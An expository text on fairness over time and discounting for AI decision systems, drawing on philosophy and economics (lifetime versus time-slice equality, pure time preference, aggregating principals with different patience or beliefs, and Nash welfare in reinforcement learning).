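A and C tie under any rule that meets two conditions, whether or not it uses square roots. First, the rule evaluates each period separately, so when two outcomes differ only in period 2, their ranking doesn't depend on what happened in period 1. Second, the rule treats Ann and Ben alike, so if both had been at 5 in period 1, it wouldn't matter which of them got 9 in period 2 and which got 1. By the first condition, it also doesn't matter when Ann had 9 and Ben had 1 in period 1. A and C differ only in who gets 9 and who gets 1 in period 2, so the rule has to rank them equally.

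The first assumption is called the *separability of times*. The corresponding assumption for people, the *separability of people*, is that Ben's wellbeing doesn't affect the ranking of two outcomes that differ only for Ann. Adding up each person's lifetime wellbeing before taking square roots preserves the separability of people but not of times. Working period by period preserves both, which is why it gives taking turns the same value as permanent disadvantage.

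John Broome examined these assumptions in *Weighing Lives*. *Risk, Death, and Well-Being* (Adler 2025) describes that book as an account of how wellbeing at particular times combines, across each life and across people, to determine how good an outcome is. Broome accepts the separability of people's lives but rejects the separability of times, because judging each period on its own ignores how long people live. Suppose either one person lives for eighty years, or two people live for forty years each, one after the other. If everyone's wellbeing is always 5, each year contains one person at 5 in both cases, so a rule that evaluates each year separately would rank one long life and two short ones equally. Broome ends up with a utilitarian ranking, so one can reject the separability of times without giving priority to the worse off.

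*Non-Egalitarianism* argues from a similar pattern that equality has no value in itself. It starts from the premise that how evenly wellbeing is spread over one person's life makes no difference. The argument has three steps when applied to Ann and Ben.

1. Under policy A, each person has one period at 9 and one at 1. By the premise, this is as good as both of them being at 5 throughout.
2. In each period, A and C both have one person at 9 and the other at 1. Each period is therefore as good under A as under C, so the two policies are equally good overall.
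3. It follows that C, which gives Ann 18 and Ben 2 over their lives, is as good as both of them being at 5 throughout.

Someone who cares about inequality between whole lives can reject the second step, that fairness can be judged one period at a time, because on that view it matters whether the same person has a wellbeing of 1 in both periods. Someone who gives priority to people in bad periods can reject the premise that the spread of wellbeing within a life doesn't matter, because on that view an even spread is better than an uneven one. A utilitarian can accept the whole argument, but anyone else has to reject at least one of these two claims.

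### Lifetimes and time slices

The *lifetime view* compares how people's whole lives go, as Nagel held that principles of equality should. The *time-slice view* compares how people fare in each period. The choice between them can change who counts as badly off. Adler (2007), in *Well-being, Inequality and Time*, argues for the lifetime view and gives the example of old people, who tend to have low incomes, poor health and few social contacts. On the time-slice view they are a disadvantaged group, but over their lifetimes they are relatively "rich" because they have already lived for many years. Adler notes that the choice also affects whether anti-poverty programmes should concentrate on people who are poor for years or on anyone who is poor now.

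McKerlie and the philosopher Larry Temkin have argued that comparing whole lives misses something. *Equality, Priority, and Time* (Kappel 2009) discusses the objection that two people can have equally good lives overall even though at any given moment one or the other is far better off. An example is a town where half the residents work as servants for the other half for thirty years, and then the two groups swap places. If everyone's life is equally good overall, there is no inequality to object to on the lifetime view. Many people would still think something was wrong in both periods. But that may be partly because servants have to obey their masters. Under Policy A, wellbeing follows the same pattern without anyone taking orders, and the unfairness is less obvious.

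A designer who wants to compare periods has to decide which ones. In *Equality of when?*, Galanis and Veneziani distinguish three methods, which compare complete lives, simultaneous periods, or corresponding periods, such as one person's old age with another's. Suppose everyone in a town is at 8 when young and 4 when old. If Ann is old while Ben is young, comparing them today shows a gap of 4, but comparing their old ages shows none. *Measuring the disvalue of inequality over time* (2003) proposes a fourth method, which matches the best part of one life with the best part of another, the second best with the second best, and so on. By this method, policy A has no inequality and policy C has a gap of 8 in both comparisons. But someone who has 5 and 5 and someone who has 9 and 1 also count as unequal, although their lifetime totals are the same.

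McKerlie thinks these distinctions matter less for people who give priority to the worse off than for people who value equality. A prioritarian can ask how well someone's life is going during a period without matching that period to one in anyone else's life, and the period need not be the present. Suppose a system could either relieve one person's mild pain today or save the medicine for another person's much worse pain next month. Under McKerlie's version of the time-slice view, it should save the medicine.

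### Where each view gives hard answers

Under the time-slice view, a choice that makes a person's own life better can count as worse. In *Matthew D. Adler*, a review of Adler's book *Well-Being and Fair Distribution*, Voorhoeve identifies this as Adler's main argument for comparing lifetimes. Suppose Ann would be at 4 this year and 9 next year. A course of physiotherapy would lower her to 3 this year and raise her to 10.2 next year, so her total would rise from 13 to 13.2. But adding the square roots of each year's wellbeing gives a score of 5 without the physiotherapy and 4.93 with it, because her loss comes in the worse year. A system using that rule would refuse her the treatment, even though it affects nobody else. Preferring policy B to policy A has the same problem, since B gives both Ann and Ben a lower lifetime total.

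Segall, a political theorist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, nevertheless argues that priority should go to people who are worse off at a given time, while equality should be judged over complete lives. On his view, priority applies within one person's life as well as between lives. A prioritarian could then accept that physiotherapy would improve Ann's life overall and still object that it makes her worst year worse. But the prioritarian would have to tell Ann that her treatment is bad because of a loss that she herself will more than recover.

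The lifetime view is hardest to accept when people who have had good lives are suffering now. Suppose Ann has a lifetime total of 100 and is in agony, while Ben has a total of 36 and a moderate headache. The only dose of a painkiller would add 1.5 to Ann's total or 1 to Ben's. Under the square-root rule, the dose counts for 0.075 if Ann gets it and 0.083 if Ben does, so it goes to Ben. He gets it because Ann's earlier life went better than his, even though she is in more pain now and the drug would help her more.

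For life-saving treatment, taking the past into account may seem fairer. Adler discusses an example by the philosopher Greg Bognar in which a single dose of a drug could give ten more healthy years to either a 20-year-old or a 70-year-old. If each year adds 1 to lifetime wellbeing, the utilitarian sum is the same whoever gets the drug. Under the square-root rule, the ten years are worth 1.00 for the younger patient and 0.58 for the older one, because the younger patient has had less life so far. Supporters call this the *fair innings* principle. Adler and his colleagues proved that if a younger and an older person are otherwise in similar circumstances, prioritarian rules give relatively more weight than the utilitarian sum does to reducing the younger person's risk of death. Under these rules, the value of saving someone now can also depend on her past income, so a system that applies them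 needs a record of her past.

Someone could accept the fair innings principle for life-saving drugs and still give the painkiller to Ann. McKerlie suggests that relieving intense suffering has special value, whatever kind of life the sufferer has had. This would explain why even a small reduction in severe pain may come before a larger benefit of another kind. But he warns that a priority for basic needs could still leave very old people neglected. A system that counted only needs might do little for them beyond providing food, comfort and pain relief.

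McKerlie also describes a way to combine the two views. A benefit adds more value to a person's life if it comes when she is badly off, and people whose lives contain less total value get priority. If the designer uses square roots at both stages, each person in policy A has a life worth √9 + √1 = 4. The square root of 4 is 2, and adding this for both people gives A a score of 4.00. B scores 4.12 and C scores 3.86. Unlike the period-by-period rule, this rule ranks taking turns above permanent disadvantage. But it still ranks B above A, and Ann would also be refused her physiotherapy under it, so it appeals only to someone who believes that the timing of a benefit can matter as much as its size.

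## How much should later wellbeing count, and whose patience decides?

In the calendar example, changing the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.5 changed which room the assistant booked. Over long periods, much smaller changes matter, because the system multiplies by the factor for every step of delay. At 0.99 a year, a benefit a century away counts for 0.37 of the same benefit today. At 0.97 it counts for 0.048, so a system would prevent one illness this year rather than twenty equally bad ones in a hundred years.

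Engineers have practical reasons to keep the discount factor below 1. Doing so stops the total from growing without limit when a system runs indefinitely, and it makes good policies easier to compute. But these reasons would apply even if people who fall ill in a century mattered as much as people alive now.

### Is later wellbeing worth less?

Discounting money is less controversial than discounting wellbeing. A hundred pounds today can earn interest, and if people are much richer in a century, an extra hundred pounds will do less for them. Both points concern how much wellbeing the money can produce, not how much that wellbeing matters. *Pure time preference* is the economists' term for giving wellbeing itself less weight because it comes later.

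In 1928 the mathematician and economist Frank Ramsey called discounting later wellbeing "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination. Derek Parfit agreed. He thought an injury matters no less for happening in the future than for happening a thousand miles away. He pointed out that at a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years.

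Parfit accepted that distant effects are often less certain, but thought we should allow for the uncertainty directly. A single discount factor assumes that uncertainty grows at a steady rate, whereas buried waste may be more likely to leak in 500 years than now. He also accepted that people may favour their own children over distant descendants. That might justify doing more to benefit the next generation, but he didn't think it justified seriously harming later ones.

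Some economists accept most of this and discount only for the chance that nobody will be alive to benefit. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on climate change for the British government, used a rate of 0.1 per cent a year for this reason. At that rate, a benefit a century away counts about 90 per cent as much as the same benefit today.

Kenneth Arrow, building on work by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, objected that equal weight would demand too much of people alive today. Suppose one generation could give up 5 units of wellbeing to make every later generation better off by 0.01. Equal weight requires the sacrifice if more than 500 generations follow. If the generations never end, it requires the sacrifice no matter how large it is or how small the lasting gain. Arrow concluded that a generation may give its own wellbeing somewhat more weight. One could instead conclude that people may sometimes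 refuse a sacrifice that would do more good, without giving later wellbeing less weight. Giving priority to the worse off would also reduce the demand if later generations are better off.

The economist William Nordhaus preferred a discount rate that fits how people save and invest. His 2007 climate model used 1.5 per cent a year for pure time preference, which values a benefit a century away at 0.23 of the same benefit today. This approach avoids imposing an ethical view that few people act on. However, people's savings mostly show how they weigh their own later years, and people who aren't born yet have no savings. Ann's impatience about her own pension is weak evidence of how much Ben's great-grandchildren should count.

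### Futures with no last generation

If the number of generations is finite, adding up their wellbeing without discounting treats them all alike and satisfies the Pareto principle. If it is infinite, these two requirements can conflict. Suppose the generations alternate between a wellbeing of 0 and 1 for ever:

0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …

Raising the first generation to 1 gives

1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …

The second future is better by the Pareto principle, since one generation gains and none loses. But both futures contain infinitely many generations at level 0 and infinitely many at level 1, so the second is a reordering of the first. If it doesn't matter which generation has which level, the two futures are equally good.

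A designer could adopt a weaker condition, requiring only that swapping a finite number of generations makes no difference. Some rankings of endless futures satisfy both this condition and the Pareto principle. But the economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no formula that gives every endless future a numerical score can satisfy both, which is a problem for an AI system whose objective is a number.

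Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes this conflict as a known tension in choices over time. A discounted sum satisfies the Pareto principle but favours early generations, while a long-run average favours no generation but doesn't change even if the first million become miserable. The economist Graciela Chichilnisky proposed a compromise that gives weight to both the early generations and the endless series of later ones.

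Another way to avoid an infinite total is to assume that humanity has some chance of ending each year. If that chance is always 0.1 per cent, the expected total is a sum with a discount factor of 0.999, which gives later generations less weight only because they are less likely to exist. If the chance of ending shrinks too quickly, the expected total may still be infinite.

### Constantine and Patience

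So far a single discount factor has applied to everyone, but a system may have several *principals*, the people on whose behalf it acts, and they may differ in patience for good reasons. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, cite an estimate from Canadian data that the wife of a 65-year-old man can expect to have about 50 per cent more years left to live than he does. She therefore has more reason than he does to care about their savings in twenty years.

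In their example, Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 a day and Patience has one of 0.8. They share whatever they choose, and they choose by adding up their discounted scores. If they can have 10 units today or 15 tomorrow, the totals are

10 + 10 = 20 and 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5

so they take the 10. If both options come a day later, the totals become

10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35

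and they prefer to wait for the 15. If they decide afresh when the next day arrives, they will take the 10 after all. Yet Constantine always preferred the 10 and Patience always preferred the 15, and neither has changed their mind.

The couple behave like someone with a *present bias*, who is impatient about today and more patient about later. This happens because Constantine's stake in distant rewards shrinks faster than Patience's. Their combined discount factor is 0.65 between today and tomorrow, the average of their individual factors. It rises to 0.68 between tomorrow and the day after, and gradually approaches Patience's 0.8.

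Jackson and Yariv prove that the problem isn't limited to adding up scores. If people's discount factors differ, any way of combining their preferences that respects unanimous agreement must either follow one person's preferences or be inconsistent over time. The later journal version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), reports that voting methods that don't simply follow one person lead to circles of preference, like the one among Ann, Ben and Cara in the discussion of Arrow's theorem. Zuber's *The aggregation of preferences* (2011) shows, in a related result, that a group's ranking can respect unanimity, stay consistent over time and ignore the past only under strict conditions. If the ranking must also stay the same when both options are delayed equally, everyone must have the same constant discount rate. Zuber allows each person a separate stream of benefits, so the difficulty isn't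 limited to couples who share everything.

### Play today, work tomorrow

Pitis shows how the same problem can lead a system to its worst available outcome. His example has one agent with two objectives, but these could equally belong to two principals. Each day the agent either works or plays. A day of play is worth 0.5 to the play objective, which has a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3 to the work objective, which has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds up the two discounted totals:

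| Plan | Calculation | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Play for ever | 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work for ever | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work for ever | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it prefers to play for one more day. It puts off work forever and ends up with a value of 1.00, the lowest in the table.

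A *memoryless policy*, which chooses based only on the present situation, cannot carry out the best plan of playing on the first day and working after that. The situation is the same every day, so the policy cannot distinguish the first day from later ones. If it chose at random each day, it would sometimes work on the first day or play on a later one.

### Why fixed weights fail

Pitis then proves that the problem is general. He asks for a group ranking that meets four conditions.

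1. The group and each individual satisfy the expected-utility axioms from Harsanyi's theorem.
2. The group and each individual are *dynamically consistent*, so a plan that is best today is still best when its later steps come due.
3. If every individual is indifferent between two options, the group is too (Pareto indifference).
4. The method works whatever preferences the individuals have, and each individual's preferences can make a difference to the result.

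Pitis uses Pareto indifference instead of the full Pareto principle so that the group can refuse to satisfy a sociopath's preferences. His proof compares two ways of doing the same calculation. Let γ₁ and γ₂ be Ann's and Ben's discount factors, and let γ be the group's. By Harsanyi's theorem, the group's score is a weighted sum of Ann's and Ben's scores, with weights a and b. Suppose two plans start with the same action today and differ from tomorrow onwards. Judged from tomorrow, the first plan is better than the second by x for Ann and by y for Ben (either may be negative).

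If the designer works out what the difference is worth to each person today and then combines the results, she gets

aγ₁x + bγ₂y

If she combines their scores tomorrow and then applies the group's discount factor, she gets

γ(ax + by)

Both expressions measure how much better the first plan is for the group today, so they must be equal for any two plans she compares. By mixing plans in a lottery, she can find a pair that leaves Ben indifferent but not Ann. Then y is 0, and the equation reduces to γ = γ₁. A pair that leaves only Ann indifferent gives γ = γ₂. The group's discount factor must therefore equal both Ann's and Ben's, which is impossible if theirs differ.

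The conflict disappears if everyone has the same discount factor. Pitis mentions that it would also disappear if there were one correct degree of patience, which a system could apply to everyone regardless of their preferences. Someone who agrees with Ramsey might welcome this for decisions that affect future generations, but it is harder to defend when the decision affects only Ann and Ben and one of them simply wants to enjoy something sooner.

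### Weights that follow each person's patience

The proof assumes that the weights a and b are the same tomorrow as today. Pitis avoids the contradiction by letting them change. After each step, the system multiplies each person's weight by that person's own discount factor.

In the example, play and work both start with a weight of 1. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. On the second day, another day of play followed by work for ever scores

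0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 3) = 2.68

and starting work at once scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.70. The agent therefore starts work, as it had planned. The system needs to remember only one extra number for each person, not everything that has happened.

In *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, a reply to Jackson and Yariv, Millner and Heal (2016) arrive at weights of the same form. They distinguish dynamic consistency from *time invariance*, which means ranking future options the same way whatever the date. Individuals with a constant discount factor have both properties, but a group whose members differ in patience can have only one. Jackson and Yariv's result assumes time invariance, so it doesn't rule out a consistent group whose weights change. If Constantine's weight falls to 0.5 and Patience's to 0.8 after a day, the couple still compare 13 with 13.35 and wait for the 15.

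The distinction also affects what we can learn from Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiments, in which participants chose payments for other people whose discount factors differed. Three quarters of participants showed a present bias, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent by the researchers' definition. Millner and Heal object that participants made each choice once and never had to decide later whether to carry on with an earlier plan. They also cite a study of household spending by Adams and colleagues (2014), which rejected fixed weights for husbands and wives but found considerable support for weights that change in this way.

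Millner and Heal show that using these changing weights is equivalent to keeping the weights fixed and discounting everyone's benefits back to a common starting date. After ten days, Constantine's weight is less than 1 per cent of Patience's. This may look unfair to impatient people, but his weight is low because, on day one, he cared very little about day ten.

Millner and Heal illustrate the difference between fixed and changing weights with Ada and Bertha, twins who inherit a fortune at 60 and receive equal shares. Ada is impatient and spends most of hers within ten years, while Bertha saves. A planner with fixed weights who returned when the twins were 70 would divide the remaining money equally again, giving Ada some of Bertha's savings. A planner with changing weights would leave the money where it was. Millner and Heal expect most people to think Bertha should keep her savings.

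That judgement seems right when Ada has spent the money on fast cars, but it depends partly on the fact that she chose to. If she were destitute and in pain at 70, the time-slice view would give the planner a reason to help her, however much she had enjoyed her sixties. Changing the weights makes a plan consistent, but it doesn't show that the people who made it should be bound by it.

### The first day decides

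Dynamic consistency requires a plan to remain best on every later day, so the first day's preferences determine the whole plan. Later preferences count only if they were taken into account on the first day. Pitis considers this a strong case against using dynamic consistency to set long-term policy, because it would leave people carrying out their ancestors' wishes.

Giving every generation a positive weight in the original plan doesn't solve the problem. If the generations never end, the weights have to shrink for the total to stay finite, so some finite number of early generations will hold almost all the weight. Pitis also considers choosing whichever unchanging policy scores best on a typical day. In his example, that policy is to always work, which scores 3.00 each day. This violates the Pareto principle, because playing on the first day alone would raise that day's score to 3.20 and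 leave every later day at 3.00.

Changes in the distant future have little effect on the first day's score, because it discounts them so heavily. If the agent plays once and then works for 30 days, the first day's score has already reached 3.09, whatever happens next. A system could therefore commit itself for a fixed number of days and then reset the weights. The drawback in this example is that it would play again after every reset.

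Pitis proposes a more gradual method, which he calls *historical discounting*. At each step, the system updates each person's weight as follows:

new weight = η × (old weight × person's discount factor ÷ group's discount factor) + (1 − η) × present generation's weight

The number η lies between 0 and 1. If η is 1, the original plan binds everyone forever, and if it is 0, earlier days have no influence. For values in between, their influence fades over time.

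To test this, Pitis supposes that the agent's preferences change over the first ten days. It gradually stops caring about constant play and comes to value an occasional day of play, with a discount factor of 0.9. The best plans are then:

| η | Best plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.30 | Play for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.50 | Play for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
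| 0.90 | Play once, work for 14 days, then play every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | Play once, work for 23 days, then play every 10 days | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | Play once, work for 50 days, then play every 10 days | 3.198 |
| 1.00 | Play once, then work for ever | 3.200 |

At 0.98, the result is worth only 0.002 less by the first day's preferences, and it eventually includes the occasional play that later days' preferences favour. The loss is this small because the first day's preferences give so little weight to what happens after 50 days. It would be much larger if, for example, the founders of a nature reserve cared as much about the next century as about next year. Someone also has to choose η, and a designer who does so at the beginning is still deciding how long her own preferences will last. Pitis treats how to set the group's discount factor and how to compare scores between generations as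 ethical questions, and leaves them open.

Historical discounting protects the preferences of later generations once they exist, which is different from protecting their wellbeing. Millner and Heal illustrate the difference with the example of a country that discovers enough oil to pay for public goods for generations. Some citizens are generous towards future generations and others are greedy. In practice, the people alive in each period will probably decide how much oil to extract by balancing their own views.

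An impartial planner would instead combine the lifetime wellbeing of everyone, whenever they were born, and ignore what present citizens think future people deserve. She would use each person's own discount factor to value the different years of that person's life, but not to decide how much that person counted compared with someone born later. An AI system that learned its discount factor from its present users would follow the first procedure. If those users were greedy, less oil would be left by the time people born later had any say.

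### When to renovate a hotel

Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, study systems whose principals can differ both in the rewards they receive and in their patience. In their main example, only patience differs. Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. In any year they can renovate it, which costs each of them $1 million and brings in nothing else that year. After that they each earn $6 million a year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. Their discounted earnings, in millions of dollars, are:

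| When they renovate | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| After one year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| After two years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| After three years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice wants to renovate now and Bob never wants to, but their total wellbeing is highest if they wait two years. The hotel looks the same throughout those years, so the system has to keep track of how many have passed. If it decided afresh every year and gave Alice and Bob equal weight each time, it would always plan to wait another two years and would never renovate.

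A memoryless policy that chooses at random can do a little better than renovating at once or never. If it renovates with probability 1/4 each year until the work is done, the expected total is 13.67, and the most any fixed probability can achieve is about 13.68. Bahmani and colleagues attribute the 13.67 to a policy that leaves the hotel alone with probability 1/4, but under their payoffs that policy's expected total is only 13.25, so they appear to have swapped the two probabilities.

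They prove that a policy that depends only on the present state and the number of steps taken can always achieve the highest total. After a certain number of steps, this policy does whatever is best for the most patient principal and uses the others' interests only to break ties. In the hotel, Bob's stake halves each year relative to Alice's, so the policy eventually does what is best for Alice. This takes longer when the principals' discount factors are closer together. In one of their examples, with factors of about 0.526 and 0.524, the less patient principal's interests can affect the choice for 762 steps.

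Memoryless policies are simpler, but restricting a system to them doesn't make the designer's task easier. Bahmani and colleagues show that deciding whether any memoryless policy can reach a given total is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Finding the best policy that uses a counter is much quicker, unless some discount factors are extremely close together. The researchers tested their method on randomly generated problems with up to 101 principals.

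Adding up discounted totals also gives patient people more influence from the start. The same steady $3 million a year is worth 9 to Alice and only 4.5 to Bob. If a designer rescaled their scores so that a steady income counted equally for both, the best time to renovate would be after three years instead of two. Whether she should do this depends on what the discount factors represent. If Bob expects to die sooner, he may have less to gain from the hotel. If he is just as likely to be alive but thinks less about the future, the unadjusted sum underestimates how much his later years will matter to him.

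### Betting on the colour of a cake

The weights a system gives its principals may also have to change when they agree about patience but disagree about the facts. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a robot that must divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

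If the robot splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when the cake is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy in advance. A robot with fixed weights can't give them both an expected 27. Whatever the colour, it gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's share of the total weight is below one third, gives Alice the whole cake if her share is above two thirds, and splits the cake if her share is in between.

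Critch and Russell prove that a robot serving two people must multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot has since observed. Otherwise, its policy could be changed to benefit one person without a loss to the other, judged by the beliefs each held in advance. Suppose the initial weights are equal, and Alice gave a probability of 0.9 to the cake being red while Bob gave 0.1. If the cake is red, their weights become proportional to those probabilities. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving it all to Bob scores 3. When both people have the same beliefs, the multipliers are equal, so their relative weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

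*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) develops this into a method for learning systems. The system acts as if a hidden coin had decided whether it is in Alice's version of the world, where only her utility counts, or in Bob's, where only his does. Each observation that Alice predicted better than Bob makes her version more likely, so the system gives her interests more weight. The weights change much as they do for patience, except that the multiplier measures how well a person has predicted events.

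But making good predictions doesn't give someone a stronger claim to the cake. The bet also reduces the total, because whichever colour the cake is, one person gets 30 and the other gets 0, while splitting it would give them 40 between them. The bet looks attractive only because each is confident that the other is wrong. Pitis therefore suggests trying to bring people's beliefs together, especially when the system has better information than they do. If the robot knew that the two colours were equally likely, it could tell Alice and Bob that the bet was worth 15 to each, and they would both prefer to split the cake.

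Critch and Russell assume the principals already know each other's beliefs and still disagree. They hope policies of this kind could make countries more willing to share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build their own. A country might agree to such a policy because it expected its predictions to come true. The agreement would then last only if the country whose predictions failed still honoured it as its influence over the system shrank.

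## How can a learning system pursue fairness over time?

To treat people fairly over time, a system usually needs a record of what each person has received, whereas it only had to count the years to renovate the hotel at the right time. Standard training methods don't provide such a record. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries out actions, receives rewards and gradually learns a policy that earns more reward in total.

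### Ten goods for two people

Suppose a system can give one good to either Ann or Ben on each of ten turns, and each good adds 1 to the recipient's wellbeing. Standard methods assume that the total reward from now on is this turn's reward plus the total from the next turn on. A weighted sum of wellbeing fits this assumption, because the system can calculate the sum for each turn separately and add up the results.

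But a weighted sum does not reward sharing. With equal weights, every policy scores 10, including one that gives everything to Ann. If Ben's weight is even slightly larger, the best policy gives all ten goods to him. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) imagine a delivery company with this problem. Its system maximises completed deliveries and neglects some districts. When the engineers increase the weights for those districts, the system neglects others.

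Nash welfare, the product of people's wellbeing, favours sharing if the system applies it to totals over time rather than to each turn separately. On any single turn, one person gets 1 and the other gets 0, so the product is 0 whoever receives the good. Over ten turns, alternating between Ann and Ben scores 5 × 5 = 25, while always choosing Ann scores 10 × 0 = 0. The best choice on each turn therefore depends on who got the earlier goods. If Ann has 5 and Ben has 4, giving the last good to Ben makes the product 25, while giving it to Ann makes it 24. If Ann has 4 and Ben has 5, the better choice is Ann.

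Chance complicates this further. If the system tosses a coin each turn, Ann and Ben can each expect 5 goods, but the split may turn out to be 6 to 4, with a product of 24, or 8 to 2, with a product of 16. The expected product is 22.5.

| Policy | Expected product of the totals | Product of the expected totals |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben alternate | 25 | 25 |
| Ann gets every good | 0 | 0 |
| A coin toss decides each turn | 22.5 | 25 |
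| One coin toss decides who gets all ten | 0 | 25 |

### Fair beforehand or fair afterwards

The middle column shows *expected welfare*, which scores each possible outcome and then averages the scores. The last column shows the *welfare of expectations*, which averages each person's total across the possible outcomes and then scores those averages.

Under the welfare of expectations, each person has a fair expected share but no guarantee about what they will actually get. The criterion therefore ranks a single coin toss for all ten goods as highly as alternating. This is the ex ante view that supported Diamond's coin toss for the kidney. Unlike a hospital with one kidney, however, the system can divide the ten goods. Fan and colleagues prefer expected welfare because a policy can score well on the welfare of expectations and still be unfair every time it runs.

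Expected welfare gives a stronger guarantee, but it is still an average. With a coin toss each turn, there is a 1 in 512 chance that one person gets nothing, and good results in other runs can make up for that in the score. How easily they do so depends on which form of Nash welfare the designer uses. The product, its square root and the sum of the logarithms all rank certain outcomes in the same order, but they treat risk differently. The coin toss scores 90 per cent as much as alternating if the system averages the product, and about 94 per cent if it averages the square root. If the system averages the sum of the logarithms, the coin toss scores minus infinity, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. Researchers usually avoid this by adding a constant to each total before taking logarithms. The size of that constant determines how heavily the score penalises the risk of leaving someone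 with nothing.

A designer also has to decide whether to apply the welfare rule to each turn or to the totals. Hall and colleagues combine this choice with the choice between expected and actual results, which gives four criteria. In their example, a controller assigns a task twice. It can give the whole task to one person, at a cost of 10 to that person, or split it, at a cost of 8 to each. The rule is maximin, so the score is the larger of the two people's costs, and lower is better. With Ann and Ben as the two people, the scores are:

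| Policy | Each turn, expected costs | Each turn, actual costs | Totals, expected costs | Totals, actual costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the task both times | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Ann first, then Ben | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Toss a coin each time | 10 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Toss once to decide who goes first | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Judging the actual burden of each turn separately favours splitting the task, although both people would bear less overall if they took turns. The two ways of tossing a coin differ only in the last column. If the system tosses each time, there is an even chance that one person does the task twice, which cannot happen if it tosses once to decide who goes first.

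Hall and colleagues also simulate a bus operator that divides four spare buses between a city and a suburb each day for a week. The operator measures how much waiting time the spare buses save in each place and applies maximin. Demand in the city is sometimes high, and buses occasionally need repairs. When the operator equalises actual savings every day, it sends more buses to the suburb on days of high city demand, because each bus in the city then saves time for more people. Over the whole week, this produces a worse result by the Pareto principle than the other criteria do.

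When the operator equalises expected savings, it sends more buses to the city on busy days and compensates the suburb on quieter ones. This works in a typical week but leaves a large gap if every day is busy, because the suburb is never compensated. Equalising actual totals instead greatly reduces the gap in both kinds of week, because the operator tracks how far behind the suburb has fallen.

### Adding the record to the state

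If the system's state includes Ann's and Ben's running totals, standard methods can optimise Nash welfare. The designer can set the reward for each turn to the change in the product of the totals. When turns alternate between Ann and Ben, the rewards are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5, which add up to 25.

A system can alternate without this record by giving Ann the odd turns and Ben the even ones, but it needs the record when chance affects who gets what. Suppose chance gives the first good to Ann or Ben, and the system then gives out a second. If it knows who got the first, it can give the second to the other person, and the product is always 1. Without the record, it will pick the same person half the time, so the expected product is ½. Fan and colleagues extend this example to any number of people. Chance gives one person a unit, and the system must then choose one person to leave out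 while everyone else gets a unit. Without a record, the expected welfare is at most 1/n for n people, so with ten people the system achieves at most a tenth of what is possible.

The number of possible records can become very large. After ten turns with two people, there are only 11 possible pairs of totals, but after 100 turns with ten people, there are more than four trillion possible sets of totals. Fan and colleagues also prove that maximising expected Nash welfare is computationally hard even when nothing depends on chance. They start from the problem of dividing indivisible items among people who value them differently. If each item becomes one turn and each action gives it to somebody, a learning system that could always get arbitrarily close to the best policy could also solve the division problem. No fast method can do this in every case unless P ≠ NP, a widely believed conjecture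 about computation, is false. The best policy for the Nash welfare of expected rewards is much easier to compute.

The number of people also affects how much a system loses while learning. For Nash welfare, *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a lower limit on this loss that includes the factor (H/2)ⁿ, for n people and runs of H steps. With ten steps, the factor is 25 for two people and nearly 10 million for ten. This factor probably overstates the difficulty, because Nash welfare is itself a product of people's totals and can be enormous for ten people.

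### Learning a curved rule

Early work avoided part of this difficulty by judging expected totals. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses *generalised Gini* objectives, the rules discussed earlier that give people larger weights the lower they rank. With weights of 2 for the worse-off person and 1 for the better-off person, alternating scores 15 and giving everything to Ann scores 10. The paper shows that memoryless policies are enough to find fair solutions, and it adapts three deep learning algorithms, which use neural networks in place of tables. It also bounds the error from training on discounted rewards when the designer cares about the long-run average.

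Memoryless policies are enough when only expected totals count, because they can choose at random instead of keeping track of past turns. A coin toss each turn gives Ann and Ben expected totals of 5 and 5, so it also scores 15. If the designer instead applied the rule to the actual totals, the coin toss would score only about 13.8 on average. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites later work that extends generalised Gini objectives to traffic control by several cooperating systems.

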